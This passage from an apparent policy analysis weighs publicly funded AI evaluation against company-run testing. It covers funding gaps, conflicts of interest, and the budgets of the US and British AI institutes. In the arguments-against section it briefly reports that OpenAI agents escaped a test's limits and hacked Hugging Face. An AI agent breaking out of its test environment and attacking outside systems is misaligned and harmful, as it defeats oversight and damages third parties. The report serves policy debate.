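Good test methods help people who didn't pay for them. Suppose a better way to detect leaked test questions costs $3 million to develop and saves each of 100 AI buyers $100,000. The buyers would save $10 million in total, but no single buyer would spend $3 million to save $100,000. A real example of a shared method is Inspect, the British institute's free software for running AI evaluations, which DSIT calls an international reference point.

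Companies can sometimes solve this problem by pooling their money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all back the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for AI safety research. But the British institute leads it, so the project shows that companies will contribute when a government organises the work, and is weaker evidence that they would do so alone.

Some businesses want the American government to do more. Workday, which sells business software, and a software trade association signed ARI's April 2026 letter to House appropriators. They presumably expect better tests to help them sell or choose AI products, though asking taxpayers to fund those tests costs them nothing. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues more broadly that private capital cannot replace public investment in science, especially basic research.

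Developers also have a financial interest in the results of their own tests. Philanthropists can pay for independent tests, but much of their future money may come from AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, The Next Web reports. Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion, but a very bad test result could lower the companies' value and so reduce that amount.

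Funders can reduce this conflict of interest. Astralis, a European foundation, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient gives its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity by default. Public funding depends less on AI share prices, but a government may want its country's companies to do well and can suppress results that embarrass it.

Government also has classified knowledge that companies lack, which is a strong argument for publicly funded tests of nuclear, biological and hacking risks. That knowledge is much less relevant to testing whether a chatbot gives sound tax advice. Developers have shown that they will cooperate with government testers. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

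### Arguments against

Companies know their models best because they have the training data and internal records, and they can fix a fault as soon as they find it. A government tester has to learn a new system with far less money, and may spend months finding problems the company already knew about.

But knowing a model well doesn't guarantee a good test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of one of the company's tests and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Britain's AI minister for an update on the incident in its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A government laboratory could make the same mistake, so the incident is a reason to add a second tester rather than replace the first.

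There is some evidence that a second tester finds useful things. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told the British Parliament in March 2026 that his government's institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models. He was defending the institute, though, and it's unclear from that number how many the developers would have missed.

Agencies are also slow, as NIST's late spending plan and NSF's long grant cycle show. But CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 within about six weeks of its release because it already had the staff and most of the tests. For urgent work, it may therefore be better to give an existing team more stable funding before starting new grant programmes.

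A related objection is that test methods go out of date. A set of questions that costs $2 million to develop and becomes too easy after 18 months costs about $1.3 million per year of use, not counting the cost of running it. This is a good reason not to spend everything on large sets of questions, but it doesn't apply to research on statistics or experimental design, which can produce methods that last much longer. The Wilson interval, for example, is almost a century old and works for any model.

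Official tests may make people trust a system too much. In arguing for compulsory vetting, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member of Parliament, pointed out that the British institute's pre-release tests did not prevent xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her example doesn't show that the institute had checked Grok for this problem, and the institute can't block a release. But most of the public won't know what an official test covered. Testers can reduce that risk by stating prominently what they didn't test and by not giving models an overall pass.

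Large companies may benefit most from official testing. They can spare engineers to work with a government laboratory, and the tests may come to suit the way they build models. A company with 20 employees can't easily assign two of them to an evaluation for three months. This disadvantage would matter most if the law required a test before release. Publicly funded methods can help small companies, because free software such as Inspect saves them from building their own.

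### How much would be enough

No official target exists for spending on evaluation, so one way to judge whether it is enough is to estimate the cost of a particular job. Suppose the government wanted ten permanent teams of 15 people, each testing advanced models in a different field, such as cybersecurity, medicine or law. If pay and benefits matched NIST's average of $204,000 a person each year, and computing and other costs added the same amount again, each team would cost $6.1 million a year and all ten would cost $61 million. CAISI's present $11 million would pay for fewer than two teams, and the $28 million the president requested would pay for between four and five.

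By this measure, CAISI is too small for the range of work Congress and the White House have given it. The federal total may still be large enough, since even the low estimate of $90 million exceeds $61 million. But most of that money pays for research at universities and contractors, which can't simply switch to testing new models. Congress can't tell how much of the gap requires new money until agencies know what the others are already paying for.

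NITRD could provide that information fairly easily. It already asks agencies to report wireless research separately from the rest of their communications research, and it could do the same for AI evaluation.
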